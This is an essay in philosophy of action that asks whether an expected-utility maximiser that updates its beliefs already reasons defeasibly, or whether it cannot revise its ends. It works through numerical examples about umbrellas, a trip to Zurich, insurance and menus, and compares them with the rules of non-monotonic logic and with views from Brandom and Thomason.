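# Does expected-utility maximisation already capture the defeasibility of practical reasoning?

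## Defeasible reasoning, expected utility and the disagreement between them

Practical reasoning is reasoning about what to do, while theoretical reasoning is about what to believe. Much practical reasoning is *defeasible*, meaning that good reasoning can stop supporting its conclusion when the reasoner learns more. For example, a man who sets out to buy a friend a book may drop the plan when he hears that she already owns it, without having reasoned badly at any point. Expected-utility theory is the dominant mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. An agent that follows it assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and chooses the act with the highest average utility, weighted by how likely the act makes each outcome. The agent also revises its probabilities as it gets new evidence, which can change its choices. The question is whether this kind of revision accounts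 for all the defeasibility of practical reasoning, or whether people also reason about their ends in a way that such an agent cannot.

### Arguments that further information can overturn

In a deductive argument, the premises cannot all be true while the conclusion is false. If every bus on this street goes to the station, and this is a bus on this street, then it goes to the station, and learning more about buses cannot change that while both premises hold. Logicians call this kind of relation *monotonic*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives the usual definition, which is that if a set of premises entails a conclusion, so does every larger set that contains it. A relation between premises and conclusions is *non-monotonic* when adding a premise can remove a conclusion. For example, observing a thousand white swans supports the generalisation that all swans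 are white, but also observing one black swan removes that support.

The practical counterpart has this form: I want E, doing M would achieve E, so I shall do M. Asarnow's *The Reasoning View and Defeasible Practical Reasoning* gives the example of someone who intends to stay dry, believes that taking an umbrella is a means to staying dry, and so forms the intention to take one. The inference is not deductively valid, since there may be other means to E, or something better to do than E. On Asarnow's view, the conclusion is an intention, which is neither true nor false, so a good practical argument cannot be defined as one that carries truth from premises to conclusion. Some philosophers hold instead that practical reasoning ends in a belief about what one ought to do, and others that it ends in the action itself.

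Asarnow avoids this problem by talking about the norms of reasoning, the standards that sort good steps of thought from bad ones. A set of norms is defeasible if a step from some premises to a conclusion is good by those norms but is no longer good when something is added to the premises. A *defeater* is a fact that has this effect when a belief in it is added to the premises. Loui (2013) remarks in *Defeasible Decisions* that everyone thinks practical reasoning can be defeated in this way, by taking more into account, though he knew of nobody who had formalised it as defeasible reasoning before.

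Defeaters come in two kinds, which the epistemologist John Pollock named *rebutting* and *undercutting*. Suppose Ann testifies that the shop is open. If Bob testifies that it is shut, his testimony rebuts hers because it is a reason for the opposite conclusion. If Bob says only that Ann has no idea whether the shop is open, his testimony undercuts hers because it removes the support her word had provided, without giving any reason to think the shop is shut. The same distinction applies to the umbrella. If a sick neighbour needs to borrow it today, that is a reason to leave it behind, and it competes with the wish to stay dry. If the umbrella has lost most of its fabric, that is hardly a reason against carrying it, but the wish to stay dry is no longer a reason to carry it either.

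Practical reasoning is often defeated by the discovery that a premise was false. *Means* premises in particular are provisional because they rest on expectations, and *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments* (2022) makes this a formal feature of them, allowing that an instrument that has always worked may still fail. But in a case that Asarnow adapts from Bernard Williams, every premise stays true. A drinker wants to look sophisticated, and sipping from the glass in front of him will make him look sophisticated for a moment. The glass contains petrol. Once he believes this, it is no longer good reasoning to form the intention to drink, although he still wants to look sophisticated and the sip would still achieve that. Asarnow does not claim to have proved that practical norms are defeasible, and some philosophers would say that the drinker keeps a very weak reason to drink. Still,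 any account of practical reasoning has to accommodate cases of this kind.

### The expected-utility rule and conditionalisation

The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(a) = Σ P(o given a) · U(o), summed over every outcome o.

Here U is the *utility function*, which assigns numbers to fully described outcomes. Decision theorists disagree about whether to read "given a" evidentially or causally, but the two readings agree whenever the act has no bearing on the state of the world, as when the act is taking an umbrella and the state is the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives its own umbrella example. A walker gives rain a probability of 0.6. Being dry but carrying an umbrella has utility 5, being wet has utility 0, and being dry with free hands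 has utility 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, since she gets 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 · 0 + 0.4 · 10 = 4, so she should take it.

*Conditionalisation* is the standard rule for changing one's probabilities. On learning E, which now stands for a piece of evidence and not for an end, the agent replaces each probability P(A) with P(A given E):

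P_new(A) = P(A given E) = P(A and E) / P(E), where P(E) is above zero.

Suppose the walker glances at a barometer that stands high before 90% of dry days and before 15% of wet ones, and finds it high. The probability of rain together with a high reading was 0.6 · 0.15 = 0.09, and that of a high reading in any weather was 0.09 + 0.4 · 0.9 = 0.45. So:

P_new(rain) = 0.09 / 0.45 = 0.2
EU_new(leave) = 0.2 · 0 + 0.8 · 10 = 8, against 5 for taking it.

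She leaves the umbrella at home. The earlier argument for taking it was a good one, and a further fact has overturned it.

A change in utilities can also overturn the verdict. Suppose the chance of rain is still 0.6, but being dry and encumbered now has utility 4, being wet 2, and being dry with free hands 8. The order of the outcomes is the same as before, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4 and taking it 4. The encyclopedia uses these figures to show that the spacing of utilities matters as well as their order. (This is a change in what the agent values, unlike multiplying every utility by the same positive number or adding a constant to each, which makes no difference to any choice.) The example also shows that a verdict can shift because either the probabilities or the utilities have changed. Conditionalisation is a rule for updating probabilities, and it does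 not specify how to get from the old utilities to the new ones.

### What an "end" is, and what utility is

Much of the trouble in this area comes from the word "end", which has at least three meanings. An *ordinary end* is a state of affairs that someone pursues, such as becoming a doctor, and its value depends partly on what it would bring, such as an income or the chance to help the sick. A *final end* is something wanted for its own sake, and common candidates are friendship, knowledge and the absence of pain. People also call the whole utility function the agent's end, objective or goal. It differs from the other two because it is a complete account of how much of one thing is worth how much of another, in every combination of circumstances. An agent can abandon an ordinary end without changing its utility function, for example on learning that a medical career would bring little of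 what made it attractive. Changes to final ends are harder to classify. A person may want something vague for its own sake, such as a good life, and make it more definite by working out what would count as having one. It is not obvious whether she has then changed her end or found out what it was.

The word "utility" is also ambiguous. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick meant pleasure or happiness by it. Most decision theorists now mean a measure of preference, so to say that being dry has more utility for the walker than being wet is just to say that she prefers being dry. On this reading, she wants dry clothes and free hands, not utility itself, and a theorist who knows her preferences among enough gambles can find numbers that summarise them. Representation theorems make this precise by showing that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, such as transitivity, then some probability function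 and utility function together fit them.

On the other reading, utility is something the agent aims at, such as pleasure, goodness or, in a machine, a score it computes and uses to select its acts. Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, often describe the rule in a way that suggests this reading. *Expected utility*, by Fabiano, RobertM and colleagues, begins with an agent that has some way of scoring outcomes and can guess how likely its actions are to bring them about. That sounds like a procedure an agent could follow, though the wording is also compatible with the summary reading.

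The phrase "fixed objective" fits better with the view that utility is a target, since one can then ask whether the target stays the same while the agent's beliefs change. If the utility function only summarises her preferences, there is no further objective behind them to be fixed. If the walker comes to mind rain less, a different function will summarise her preferences from then on, and saying that her objective was fixed until that day means only that her preferences among fully described outcomes had not changed. The issue remains, however, because decision theory in its usual form has a rule for updating probabilities but none for moving from one utility function to the next. Someone who thinks there are good and bad ways to make that second change will want to know why there is no rule for it.

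The summary reading also creates a problem for anyone who hopes that expected utility explains defeasibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* observes that if a theorist ascribes preferences from behaviour alone, almost anything a person does can count as an attempt to maximise expected utility. A woman who cancels a holiday because her mother is ill and a woman who cancels on a whim would both count as maximisers, and the theory would not distinguish having a defeater from lacking one. Buchak (2009), in a review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, reports his related objection that utilities that merely record choices cannot explain those choices or limit what the agent may choose in a new situation. Bermúdez thinks that treating utility as objective goodness does no better, because an agent has access to what is good only through its own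 beliefs and so cannot use goodness itself to guide its choice. Buchak finds most of this convincing but resists his conclusion that decision theory cannot guide, assess or explain action. In any case, the claim that maximisers reason defeasibly is substantive only if their preferences are in some way independent of the choices they are supposed to explain.

### The two claims

The *updating reply* is the claim that an expected-utility maximiser that updates its beliefs already makes defeasible choices. Each calculation the agent performs is deductive, because the probabilities and utilities entail which act is best, whatever else is true. But the relation between the agent's evidence and its choice is not monotonic, as the barometer shows. New facts change the probabilities. A newly discovered drawback means that the act's outcome has a lower utility than the agent had supposed, and a new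 option is one more act to compare. The reply also covers both kinds of defeater. The umbrella's missing fabric lowers the probability that it will keep the agent dry, and the neighbour's need lowers the utility of taking it.

The maximiser can also allow the force of a reason to vary with context. Jonathan Dancy has argued that a feature which usually counts in favour of an act can count against it in another setting. For example, pleasure is normally a reason for an act, but not when the people it pleases are enjoying someone else's suffering. Since utilities attach to fully described outcomes, a utility function can give pleasure a high value in the first case and a negative value in the second.

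On this account, some ends can also give way. A desire for leisure may have to yield if satisfying it would wreck a career that matters more to the agent. Some defenders go further and apply the theory only to corrected desires, leaving out any that rest on a factual mistake, so that a person who gives up an aim on learning the truth about it need not count as having changed what she fundamentally values. The updating reply comes most naturally to decision theorists and economists, and to philosophers in the tradition of Hume who think that reason serves ends but does not set them. On their holistic view, practical reason aims to advance the agent's complete set of ends, and any single end may lose out to the rest. The reply assumes that the agent's model already includes whatever might turn up, which Loui, for one, denies.

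The *fixed-end objection* is that such an agent can revise its means but never its end, because its utility function stays constant. Its proponent can accept everything in the last three paragraphs. She points out that the utilities 0, 5 and 10 were the same before and after the barometer reading, and that the same would hold in any example, because conditionalisation takes a probability function and a piece of evidence and returns another probability function. It does not change the utility of a fully described outcome. So the agent can learn that medicine will not bring what it hoped for, but it cannot conclude, by updating, that what it hoped for was never worth having. People do seem to reach conclusions like that by thinking.

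In an example Asarnow uses for another purpose, Caligula wants pleasure and correctly believes that harming innocent people will give him some. Asarnow finds it plausible that a further belief, that harming them is wrong, defeats the step to an intention to harm them. But a maximiser whose utility function counts only its own pleasure could become fully confident that the harm is wrong and still make the same choice, because the utility of each outcome would be unchanged. A defender of the updating reply will answer that if the wrongness moves Caligula, he evidently cares about it, so pleasure was never the only thing in his utility function. That answer is always available, so it risks bringing back the reading on which any behaviour counts as maximising.

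The objection comes most naturally from philosophers who think we can reason about ends as well as means. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* attributes to Aurel Kolnai and Bernard Williams the view that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends, and lists Robert Audi, John Broome, Jonathan Dancy, Elijah Millgram and Candace Vogler among those who accept that some reasoning is not instrumental. Millgram applies the vocabulary of defeat directly to ends. In *Electronic Conformism and Logical Elitism* (Millgram 2025), priorities as well as facts can defeat a practical inference, and its premises and conclusions may themselves be goals or evaluations. These philosophers would not necessarily endorse the objection as worded above, which uses a view about human reasoning to criticise a certain type of agent.

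This need not embarrass decision theorists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the normative theory as a minimal account of rationality that deliberately leaves aside which desires are appropriate. Humeans will say that this omits no reasoning. They accept that people's final ends change through age, grief or the company they keep, but they think these changes happen to people, who can reason their way to them only by correcting a belief or by weighing one end against others they already have. Whether an agent with a constant utility function lacks something that a good reasoner has therefore depends on whether people can reason their way to new final ends in any other way. If they can, no amount of evidence will supply what the agent lacks.

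Both claims may be true, though, but of different ends. The updating reply is strongest for choices and ordinary ends, while the fixed-end objection is strongest for the utility function as a whole. A student who gives up medicine after a careful calculation would support both. The claims conflict only over final ends, if at all, and we can't tell from the definitions whether they do. Six cases test this, ranging from a cancelled trip to experiments on language-model agents. In each, what matters is which end is given up and what caused the change.

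## New facts, costs and options on a trip to Zurich

Someone with a plane ticket to Zurich for next week can reasonably conclude that she will be on her way there then. Millgram uses this inference to show how many things can overturn an ordinary practical conclusion. She won't go if her covid test comes back positive, the authorities reject her entry form, her alarm fails to ring, a work-to-rule stops the train to the airport, or she loses her passport. She also won't go if she learns that she needs to attend a funeral at home, even though she could still fly. If the updating reply works anywhere, it should work here, because none of these discoveries seems to change what she fundamentally wants.

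### The flight in numbers

Millgram gives no numbers for the case, so these figures are illustrative. Getting into Switzerland has a utility of 10, being turned back at the border −20, and staying home 0. The traveller thinks her chance of admission is 0.95.

EU(fly) = 0.95 · 10 + 0.05 · (−20) = 8.5
EU(stay home) = 0

She should fly. Flying is the right choice whenever her chance of admission is above two-thirds, where the expected gain equals the expected loss, so the argument doesn't depend on her being sure of getting in.

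Now her test comes back positive, and her chance of admission falls to 0.1. Flying is then worth 0.1 · 10 + 0.9 · (−20) = −17, so she stays home. The next day the laboratory calls to say it mixed up two samples and the positive one was someone else's. Her chance of admission goes back to 0.95, flying is again worth 8.5, and she returns to her original plan.

The positive test is an undercutting defeater because it makes her unlikely to reach Zurich by using the ticket, but gives her no new reason to be at home. The phone call undercuts the test result. Conditionalisation needs no special mechanism to withdraw the defeater. The traveller adds the phone call to her evidence, and her probability of admission given both the test and the call is 0.95. The 0.1 probability of admission given the test alone already included the chance of a mix-up. If 2% of positive results come from swapped samples,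 then 0.1 is the weighted average of a 0.95 chance of admission in those cases and a chance of about 0.083 in the others.

A lost passport works like the positive test. The funeral is different, because it leaves the chance of admission at 0.95 and raises the value of staying. If attending it is worth 15 to her, staying home now beats flying. Her utility function hasn't changed, even though staying home used to be worth 0. Utilities attach to fully described outcomes, and the 0 was her figure for a week in which nothing much happens at home. She would always have ranked a week with this funeral differently, but she didn't expect one.

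This reading suits Millgram's version of the story, in which the traveller learns that she needs to attend a funeral. It fits less well with his view that priorities can be defeaters too. Suppose instead that she has known about the funeral all month and has decided to miss it, but then comes to think that it matters more than the trip, without having learnt anything. Conditionalisation does not produce that change. A defender of the updating reply has to find some fact that she had failed to take into account, or else admit that her utilities have changed for reasons the theory does not explain.

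Costs are easier to handle. Suppose the airline adds a fee that lowers the utility of every outcome of flying by 9. Admission is now worth 1 and being turned back is worth −29, so flying is worth 0.95 · 1 + 0.05 · (−29) = −0.5, and she stays home after all. Then she discovers a night train, which is worth 9 after allowing for its fare and risks, so she takes it.

| What she has learnt so far | Fly | Stay home | Night train | Best choice |
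|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has a ticket | 8.5 | 0 | not known | Fly |
| Her test is positive | −17 | 0 | not known | Stay home |
| The sample was someone else's | 8.5 | 0 | not known | Fly |
| Flying carries a fee of 9 | −0.5 | 0 | not known | Stay home |
| There is a night train | −0.5 | 0 | 9 | Take the train |

The calculation also partly answers a more general worry of Millgram's. He thinks nobody can give a reasonably general explanation of why an inference that holds only "other things equal" goes through when it does. The list of exceptions is endless, so a reasoner cannot check each one. The traveller does not need to, because her 0.05 probability of failing to get in covers the alarm, the strike, the entry form and every other cause, including many she has never considered separately. The inference goes through when all of these together, weighted by how likely and how bad they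 are, do not outweigh what she stands to gain.

Millgram's own contrast is with online forms. A friend of his who was visiting the United States needed a test before she could fly home, but the booking form required an address in one of the fifty states. The programmer had turned an inference that has exceptions into one that has none. Millgram thinks adding rules to the form is a poor remedy, because each kind of exception may be too rare to justify its own rule, while the rare kinds together make up most of the failures. (He does not extend this analysis of rules to trained neural networks.) An expected-utility calculation is less rigid than the form, since it can add up any number of small chances without a rule for each. Like the form, though, it needs someone to list the acts and outcomes beforehand, and possibilities missing from that list are a separate difficulty.

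### Support as a non-monotonic relation

The pattern in the table can be stated exactly. Take an agent's probabilities before the evidence comes in, her utility function and the set of acts open to her, and hold all of these fixed. Then, for any evidence E with a probability above zero:

E supports act a if and only if EU(a given E) ≥ EU(b given E) for every available act b.

Here EU(a given E) is a's expected utility after the agent conditionalises on E. If two acts tie for the highest expected utility, E supports both. The traveller's ticket supports flying, but the ticket together with the positive test does not, so support is non-monotonic. It inherits this feature from conditional probability, which Hawthorne (1986), in *A Semantic Approach to Non-Monotonic Entailments*, calls the oldest and most widely respected example of non-monotonic inference.

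Pearl (2013), in *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory*, gives a very similar reading of ordinary advice. On his account, "you ought to do A if C" means that, once you observe or know C, doing A has a much higher expected utility than not doing it. He works with orders of magnitude instead of exact numbers. Each possible world has a utility rank and a degree of surprise, which is 0 if the world is a serious possibility. In his umbrella example, rain from a clear sky has a surprise of 1, and being out in the rain without an umbrella has a utility rank of −1. The advice to take an umbrella holds when it is cloudy, because getting wet is then a serious possibility, but not when the sky is clear, because the surprise of rain cancels the badness of getting wet.

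Being non-monotonic is not much of a merit in a relation, since a rule that picked conclusions at random would be non-monotonic too. In *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor complain that researchers had nearly always described non-monotonic reasoning by the property it lacks, monotonicity, and they look for properties it ought to have. They read their relation as "if α, normally β", and their weakest system contains what they consider the minimum for anything that deserves to be called a logic. Two of that system's rules matter here.

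*Cautious monotonicity* lets a reasoner add a premise she already expected to be true. If α normally brings β, and α normally brings γ, then α and β together normally bring γ. In an example from Kraus and colleagues, someone expects rain tonight and expects a horse called Fireball to win tomorrow. She should still expect Fireball to win if it does rain. *Cut* lets her drop such a premise. If α and β together normally bring γ, and α normally brings β, then α alone normally brings γ. If she expects rain, and expects Fireball to win if it rains, she should expect Fireball to win. Together, the rules mean that when something expected turns out to be true, no other conclusion changes.

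The support relation breaks both rules, once they are adapted slightly to allow for a conclusion that is an act and an added premise that is still a belief. Cautious monotonicity becomes the rule that if E supports a, and E makes F very probable, then E and F together support a. Suppose insurance on a house costs 1 and there is a 1% chance of a fire that would cost an uninsured owner 200.

EU(insure) = −1
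EU(go without) = 0.01 · (−200) = −2

The owner should insure. If we add the premise that there will be no fire, which has a probability of 0.99, insuring still costs 1 and going without costs nothing, so the owner should go without. Cut fails on the same figures because the owner's evidence makes "no fire" very probable and "no fire" supports going without, but the evidence alone supports insuring.

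Part of the trouble comes from probability alone. Kraus and colleagues point out that both rules fail if "normally" means that a conditional probability exceeds some threshold below 1. But the failures are mild when the probabilities are high. If rain has a probability of 0.9 and so does Fireball's winning, the probability that Fireball wins given rain is at least 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, so it can fall only just below a threshold of 0.9. *Precise Propagation of Upper and Lower Probability Bounds in System P* calculates exactly how far the probability can fall under each of the standard rules. Once utilities matter, high probabilities no longer keep the failures mild. However small the chance of fire, a large enough loss makes insurance worth buying, and adding the premise "no fire" then reverses the choice, even if that premise was already arbitrarily close to certain. Pearl's ranks do not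 avoid this, because he subtracts an outcome's surprise from its badness, so a bad enough disaster still counts when it is very surprising. Only full certainty restores the rules, since conditionalising on something that already has a probability of 1 changes nothing.

This is not a defect in the maximiser, because the owner is right to insure. Cautious monotonicity is a sensible rule for forming expectations, since someone who expects no fire and then learns that there was none should not change her other expectations. But it is a bad rule for deciding what to do about outcomes she doesn't expect.

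Dubois, Fargier and Prade (2013), in *Decision-Making under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty*, show how much a theory of choice has to give up to keep the rules of cautious monotonicity and cut. They try to rank acts using only an order of events by likelihood and an order of consequences by desirability. One act ranks above another if the states in which it does better are, taken together, more likely than those in which it does worse. Ordinary probabilities can make this ranking circular. In their example of three acts and six states, the first act does better than the second, the second better than the third, and the third better than the first, each with a probability of 5/9. The circles disappear if likelihood comes from possibility theory, in which an event is exactly as possible as its most possible state. The resulting consequence relation obeys both rules.

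Applied to the house, though, that method recommends going without insurance. Going without does better unless there is a fire, and "no fire" is the more possible event. The size of the loss makes no difference. Dubois and colleagues find that the method either settles very little or leads to very risky decisions. A critic who faults expected utility for breaking the standard rules should therefore say whether she would give up those rules or accept going without insurance.

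Another standard rule, called *or*, concerns reasoning by cases. If α normally brings γ, and β normally brings γ, then "α or β" normally brings γ. Its practical version is that if E supports an act and F supports it too, then so does "E or F". When E and F cannot both be true, this holds. Let D be the expected utility of act a minus that of some rival act b. Then:

D(E or F) = [P(E) · D(E) + P(F) · D(F)] / [P(E) + P(F)]

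This is a weighted average of D(E) and D(F), so if neither is negative, the average isn't either, and the same holds for every rival act. A closely related idea is the sure-thing principle of Leonard Savage, whose axioms are the classic foundation for expected utility. It implies that an agent who would prefer a to b if some event happened, and also if it didn't, should prefer a to b without waiting to find out.

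The rule can fail when E and F overlap. Suppose a festival will take place in a nearby town on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, with equal probability, and the traveller has to decide now whether to book an excursion. Compared with not booking, the excursion is worth −3 if the festival is on Monday, +5 if it is on Tuesday and −3 if it is on Wednesday. Booking is better by an average of 1 given "Monday or Tuesday", and also given "Tuesday or Wednesday". But the disjunction of these two premises covers all three days, for which the average is (−3 + 5 − 3)/3, or −1/3, so she should not book. The rule fails here because both arguments include Tuesday, the only good day, but each includes only one of the two bad days.

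This can seem paradoxical, because she would book on hearing either piece of information and knows that one of them must be true. Whether she should book on hearing one, however, depends on how she would come to hear it. A friend who knows the day might send her either "Monday or Tuesday" or "Tuesday or Wednesday", tossing a coin to choose if the day is Tuesday. The friend would then be certain to send "Monday or Tuesday" if the festival is on Monday, but would have only an even chance of sending it if the festival is on Tuesday. On receiving that message, she should give Monday a probability of 2/3 and Tuesday 1/3, which makes the excursion worth −3 · 2/3 + 5 · 1/3 = −1/3. She should not book on that message or, by symmetry, on the other. The rule holds for these messages because she will receive exactly one of them, which makes them mutually exclusive, and it fails only for propositions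 that can both be true.

Relations that involve probability but no utilities can also break the *or* rule. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) studies a way of deriving qualitative beliefs from probabilities using a threshold, and proves that whenever there are at least three outcomes, some probability assignments violate *or*, whatever the threshold between one half and 1. The same relation satisfies *rational monotonicity*, which is more permissive than cautious monotonicity because it lets a reasoner add any premise she does not already expect to be false. The insurance example breaks that rule as well. Hawthorne and Makinson (2007), in *The quantitative/qualitative watershed for rules of uncertain inference*, treat such differences as systematic and chart which rules hold for relations built from quantities and which for relations built qualitatively.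 *On Trivalent Logics, Compound Conditionals, and Probabilistic Deduction Theorems* (2023) shows where the two kinds agree, since cautious monotonicity, cut and *or* are all valid there in the sense that if the premises are certain, so is the conclusion.

So the support relation is non-monotonic, but it does not follow the best-known logics of non-monotonic inference. That counts against the claim that expected utility reproduces what those logics describe. It barely weakens the updating reply, which is about whether the maximiser's choices are defeasible where they should be. In the examples above, the maximiser's verdicts look better than those the logical rules would have given.

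### Adding an option

Unlike the other discoveries, the night train adds an available act. Suppose a has the highest expected utility among the original acts, and a new act c becomes available. If the agent's evidence about the old acts stays the same, so do their expected utilities. If c beats a, the agent should switch to c; otherwise a remains a best choice. Adding c cannot make another old act better than a. A traveller who was going to fly might therefore take the night train instead, but its availability would not lead her to stay at home.

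Choices sometimes seem to violate this. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957) describes a man who walks into a modest restaurant in a strange city, where the waiter offers him salmon at $2.50 or steak at $4. He would order the steak in a first-rate restaurant, but he does not trust this one, so he orders the salmon. The waiter then comes back and apologises for not mentioning that the chef also has fried snails and frogs' legs, at $4.50 each. The man detests both, but he is delighted by the news and changes his order to steak.

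He has learnt something about the kitchen. Suppose that the salmon is worth 6 to him wherever he eats it, and that the steak is worth 10 from a good kitchen and 0 from a bad one. Before he hears the menu, he thinks there is an even chance that the kitchen is good. He also believes that 80% of good kitchens in restaurants like this serve snails, against 10% of bad ones. Treat the short menu and the long one as two separate cases:

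P(good given no snails) = (0.5 · 0.2) / (0.5 · 0.2 + 0.5 · 0.9) ≈ 0.18, so the steak is worth about 1.8
P(good given snails) = (0.5 · 0.8) / (0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.1) ≈ 0.89, so the steak is worth about 8.9

The salmon's expected utility is 6 with either menu, while the steak's rises from 1.8 with the short menu to 8.9 with the long one, so the best choice changes from salmon to steak. The snails, which might be worth −5 to him, are never close to being the best option. This is consistent with the principle about added options, because that principle assumes constant evidence, and the longer menu changed the man's evidence as well as his options. If the café next door offered to send over a plate of snails, he would have another option but no new evidence about the kitchen, and he should stick to the salmon.

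An option that the traveller has no intention of taking could also change her decision, even before the fee and the night train come up. Suppose the airline starts selling insurance against refusal at the border, at a price she would never pay. If she takes this as a sign that many passengers are having trouble, and lowers her estimate of her chance of admission to 0.6, then flying is worth 6 − 8 = −2 and she stays at home.

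New facts can create options, too. Pearl warns that averaging utilities over possible outcomes treats the agent as passive, when she may be able to respond to what she has learnt. His example is the news that Joe has gone to get his gun, which is less alarming to someone who can leave in the next taxi. After her positive result, the traveller could ask for a second test. If the test is certain to expose a mix-up, and the chance of a mix-up is 2%, it is worth 0.02 · 8.5 = 0.17 to her, because she would fly if it exposed one and stay at home otherwise. She should pay for the test if it costs less than that. A model whose only acts were flying and staying at home would leave out this option.

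Amartya Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) collects further cases in which what someone chooses depends on what else is on offer. In one, which resembles the diner case, a man would accept a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but he goes home if the same acquaintance offers him a choice of tea or cocaine, because he learns something about his host from the offer of cocaine. Other cases involve no new information. A polite guest who finds one apple left in the bowl takes nothing, though she would have taken that apple if there had been another beside it. Sen also points out that going without food counts as fasting only if food is available.

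An expected-utility theorist can accommodate the guest by describing the outcomes more fully. Taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different outcomes, and she assigns them different utilities. Her choices then don't violate the principle about added options, but only because the second apple has changed what it means to take the first. If a theorist may do this whenever a choice looks inconsistent, the difficulty about inferring preferences from behaviour returns. Sen concludes that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without knowing what the person is trying to do.

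A fuller description is reasonable when we have independent evidence that the agent cares about the difference. If the guest also leaves the last slice of cake and the last free chair, we can reasonably say that she minds taking the last of things. So the updating reply can handle menus, provided something other than the choice itself determines what goes into an outcome.

### Calculation and inference

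Someone could accept all of this and still object that the maximiser does not reason, because recalculating a total whenever an input changes is different from withdrawing a conclusion for a reason.

Brandom (1998), in *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning*, gives a well-developed account of what defeasible practical reasoning would be. He thinks that "It is raining, so I shall open my umbrella" is a good inference as it stands. Donald Davidson and many others would call it incomplete without the premise that the speaker wants to stay dry, because it would be a bad inference for someone who didn't. Brandom replies that we know only that it would be bad for someone with a contrary desire, such as Gene Kelly's desire to sing and dance in the rain. To conclude that the wish to stay dry was a hidden premise, we would have to assume that good inferences are monotonic, meaning that adding premises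 never makes them bad.

Brandom thinks the same is true of reasoning about facts. If I strike this dry, well-made match, it will light. If I strike it in a very strong electromagnetic field, it won't. If the match is also inside a Faraday cage, which blocks the field, it will, but if the room also has no oxygen, it won't. Each added premise reverses the conclusion, as it does for the traveller. He thinks adding "other things being equal" to the original inference doesn't make it monotonic, because no one could list in advance everything the phrase rules out. We use the phrase only to acknowledge that the inference has exceptions.

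If the desire is not a premise, it must have some other function, and Brandom suggests that "I want to stay dry" makes explicit which inferences the speaker endorses. Someone who accepts the step from rain to opening an umbrella will usually also accept steps to standing under an awning or staying in the car, and attributing the desire to her means attributing this whole pattern. Other patterns do not depend on desire. If the rule is that bank employees wear neckties, an employee on his way to work has a reason to wear one, whether or not he wants to or even realises that he has the reason.

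If utilities only summarise an agent's preferences, there may be little disagreement between expected-utility theory and Brandom about the umbrella example. The theory looks like the view he rejects because utilities enter into every calculation, but on this reading they are not extra premises that the agent consults, and they record something close to what he thinks a statement of desire makes explicit. The necktie example is harder to accommodate, since whether E supports an act always depends on the agent's own utilities, while Brandom's employee has his reason regardless of them. But this is the old dispute over whether all reasons depend on what an agent wants, and people on either side can agree that practical reasoning is defeasible.

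The logician Richmond Thomason objects more directly. In *Wat is a Joint Goal?*, Dastani and van der Torre report his observation that classical decision theory neglects the question of correct inference, and that even simple practical reasoning needs a mechanism whose conclusions are non-monotonic in the agent's beliefs. In their example, a thirsty person who wants a drink concludes that he should go to the pub, but if he also believes that the pub is closed, he concludes that he should go to the shop instead.

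A maximiser can easily reach these conclusions too. Suppose a drink at the pub is worth 10, a wasted walk there is worth −1, the shop is worth 6, and the pub is open with a probability of 0.9. Going to the pub is then worth 8.9, which beats the shop. Once he learns that the pub is closed, going there is worth −1, and the shop is better. But the calculation doesn't show how the shop came up, because it included the shop from the start. A thirsty man may not think of the shop until he has ruled out the pub, and he thinks of it then because he still wants a drink and is looking for another way to get one.

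Thomason (2016), in *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning*, develops the complaint with everyday examples. A restaurant with a moderately sized menu and wine list offers more than 400,000 possible meals, and no diner compares them all. People quickly settle on something reasonable, think of a few alternatives and weigh them up. A factory scheduler has to meet delivery dates, keep the machines busy, finish each job quickly and avoid disruption, and it is not clear that any single utility function could reconcile these aims to all the managers' satisfaction. Thomason accepts that calculation is a form of reasoning, though not an inferential one in his sense, and that a general account of practical reasoning will need calculations that combine probability with utility. But he denies that practical reasoning consists only of such calculations.

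The Bayesian can treat expected utility as a standard rather than a procedure: it specifies which choice a body of evidence supports but not how to find that choice. Logics of defeasible inference are similar. Kraus and colleagues define which conclusions follow from which premises, and leave the procedure for deriving them to later work. Dastani and van der Torre admit that their logic identifies the best decision without telling the agent how to find it. If this omission disqualifies expected utility as an account of reasoning, it disqualifies these rival logics too. A diner who considers four dishes out of thousands may be doing what the standard would recommend, once the time and effort of comparing more dishes are taken into account.

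The calculation also has more structure than "recomputing" suggests. Between the positive test and the phone call, the traveller's figures show which consideration changed the verdict, by how much, and what would have changed it back. The test mattered because it lowered her chance of admission, and it would not have mattered had the chance stayed above two-thirds. This is a good part of what we want when we ask for someone's reasons, but the same figures would also fit a traveller who stayed at home on a whim. No formal theory, logical or probabilistic, can settle by itself whether her choice depended on the evidence in the way the calculation describes, because that is a question about her psychology.

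Someone who shares Brandom's view of meaning could raise a more basic objection. The laws of probability hold whatever the sentences are about, so they cannot explain what the sentences mean. The traveller has to understand "I shall be admitted" before she can give it a probability of 0.95. On Brandom's view, understanding it largely means knowing what follows from it, what counts as evidence for it and what it excludes. If so, she must be competent at defeasible inference before she can assign any probabilities, and probability theory cannot be the foundation of that competence.

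A Bayesian can accept most of this. The rule that the probabilities of exclusive possibilities add up does not determine which possibilities are exclusive. The traveller knows that admission and refusal at the same border exclude each other because she understands the words, and the calculus presupposes that knowledge. Her probabilities then express her grasp of such connections in degrees, since a positive test counts heavily against admission while a long queue at the border hardly counts at all. If the objection is right, expected utility is not a theory of how sentences come to have meaning. The updating reply is compatible with this, because it concerns agents who already understand their situation. Neither Brandom's account of meaning nor Thomason's examples show the traveller making the wrong choice about Zurich.

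Thomason's remaining point is harder to answer. He notes that an agent has to reason to get a practical problem into a form that allows calculation, and that she can do this well or badly. The traveller began her calculation with two acts and three outcomes. She then applied conditionalisation and the maximising rule, but neither had determined which acts and outcomes she should consider.

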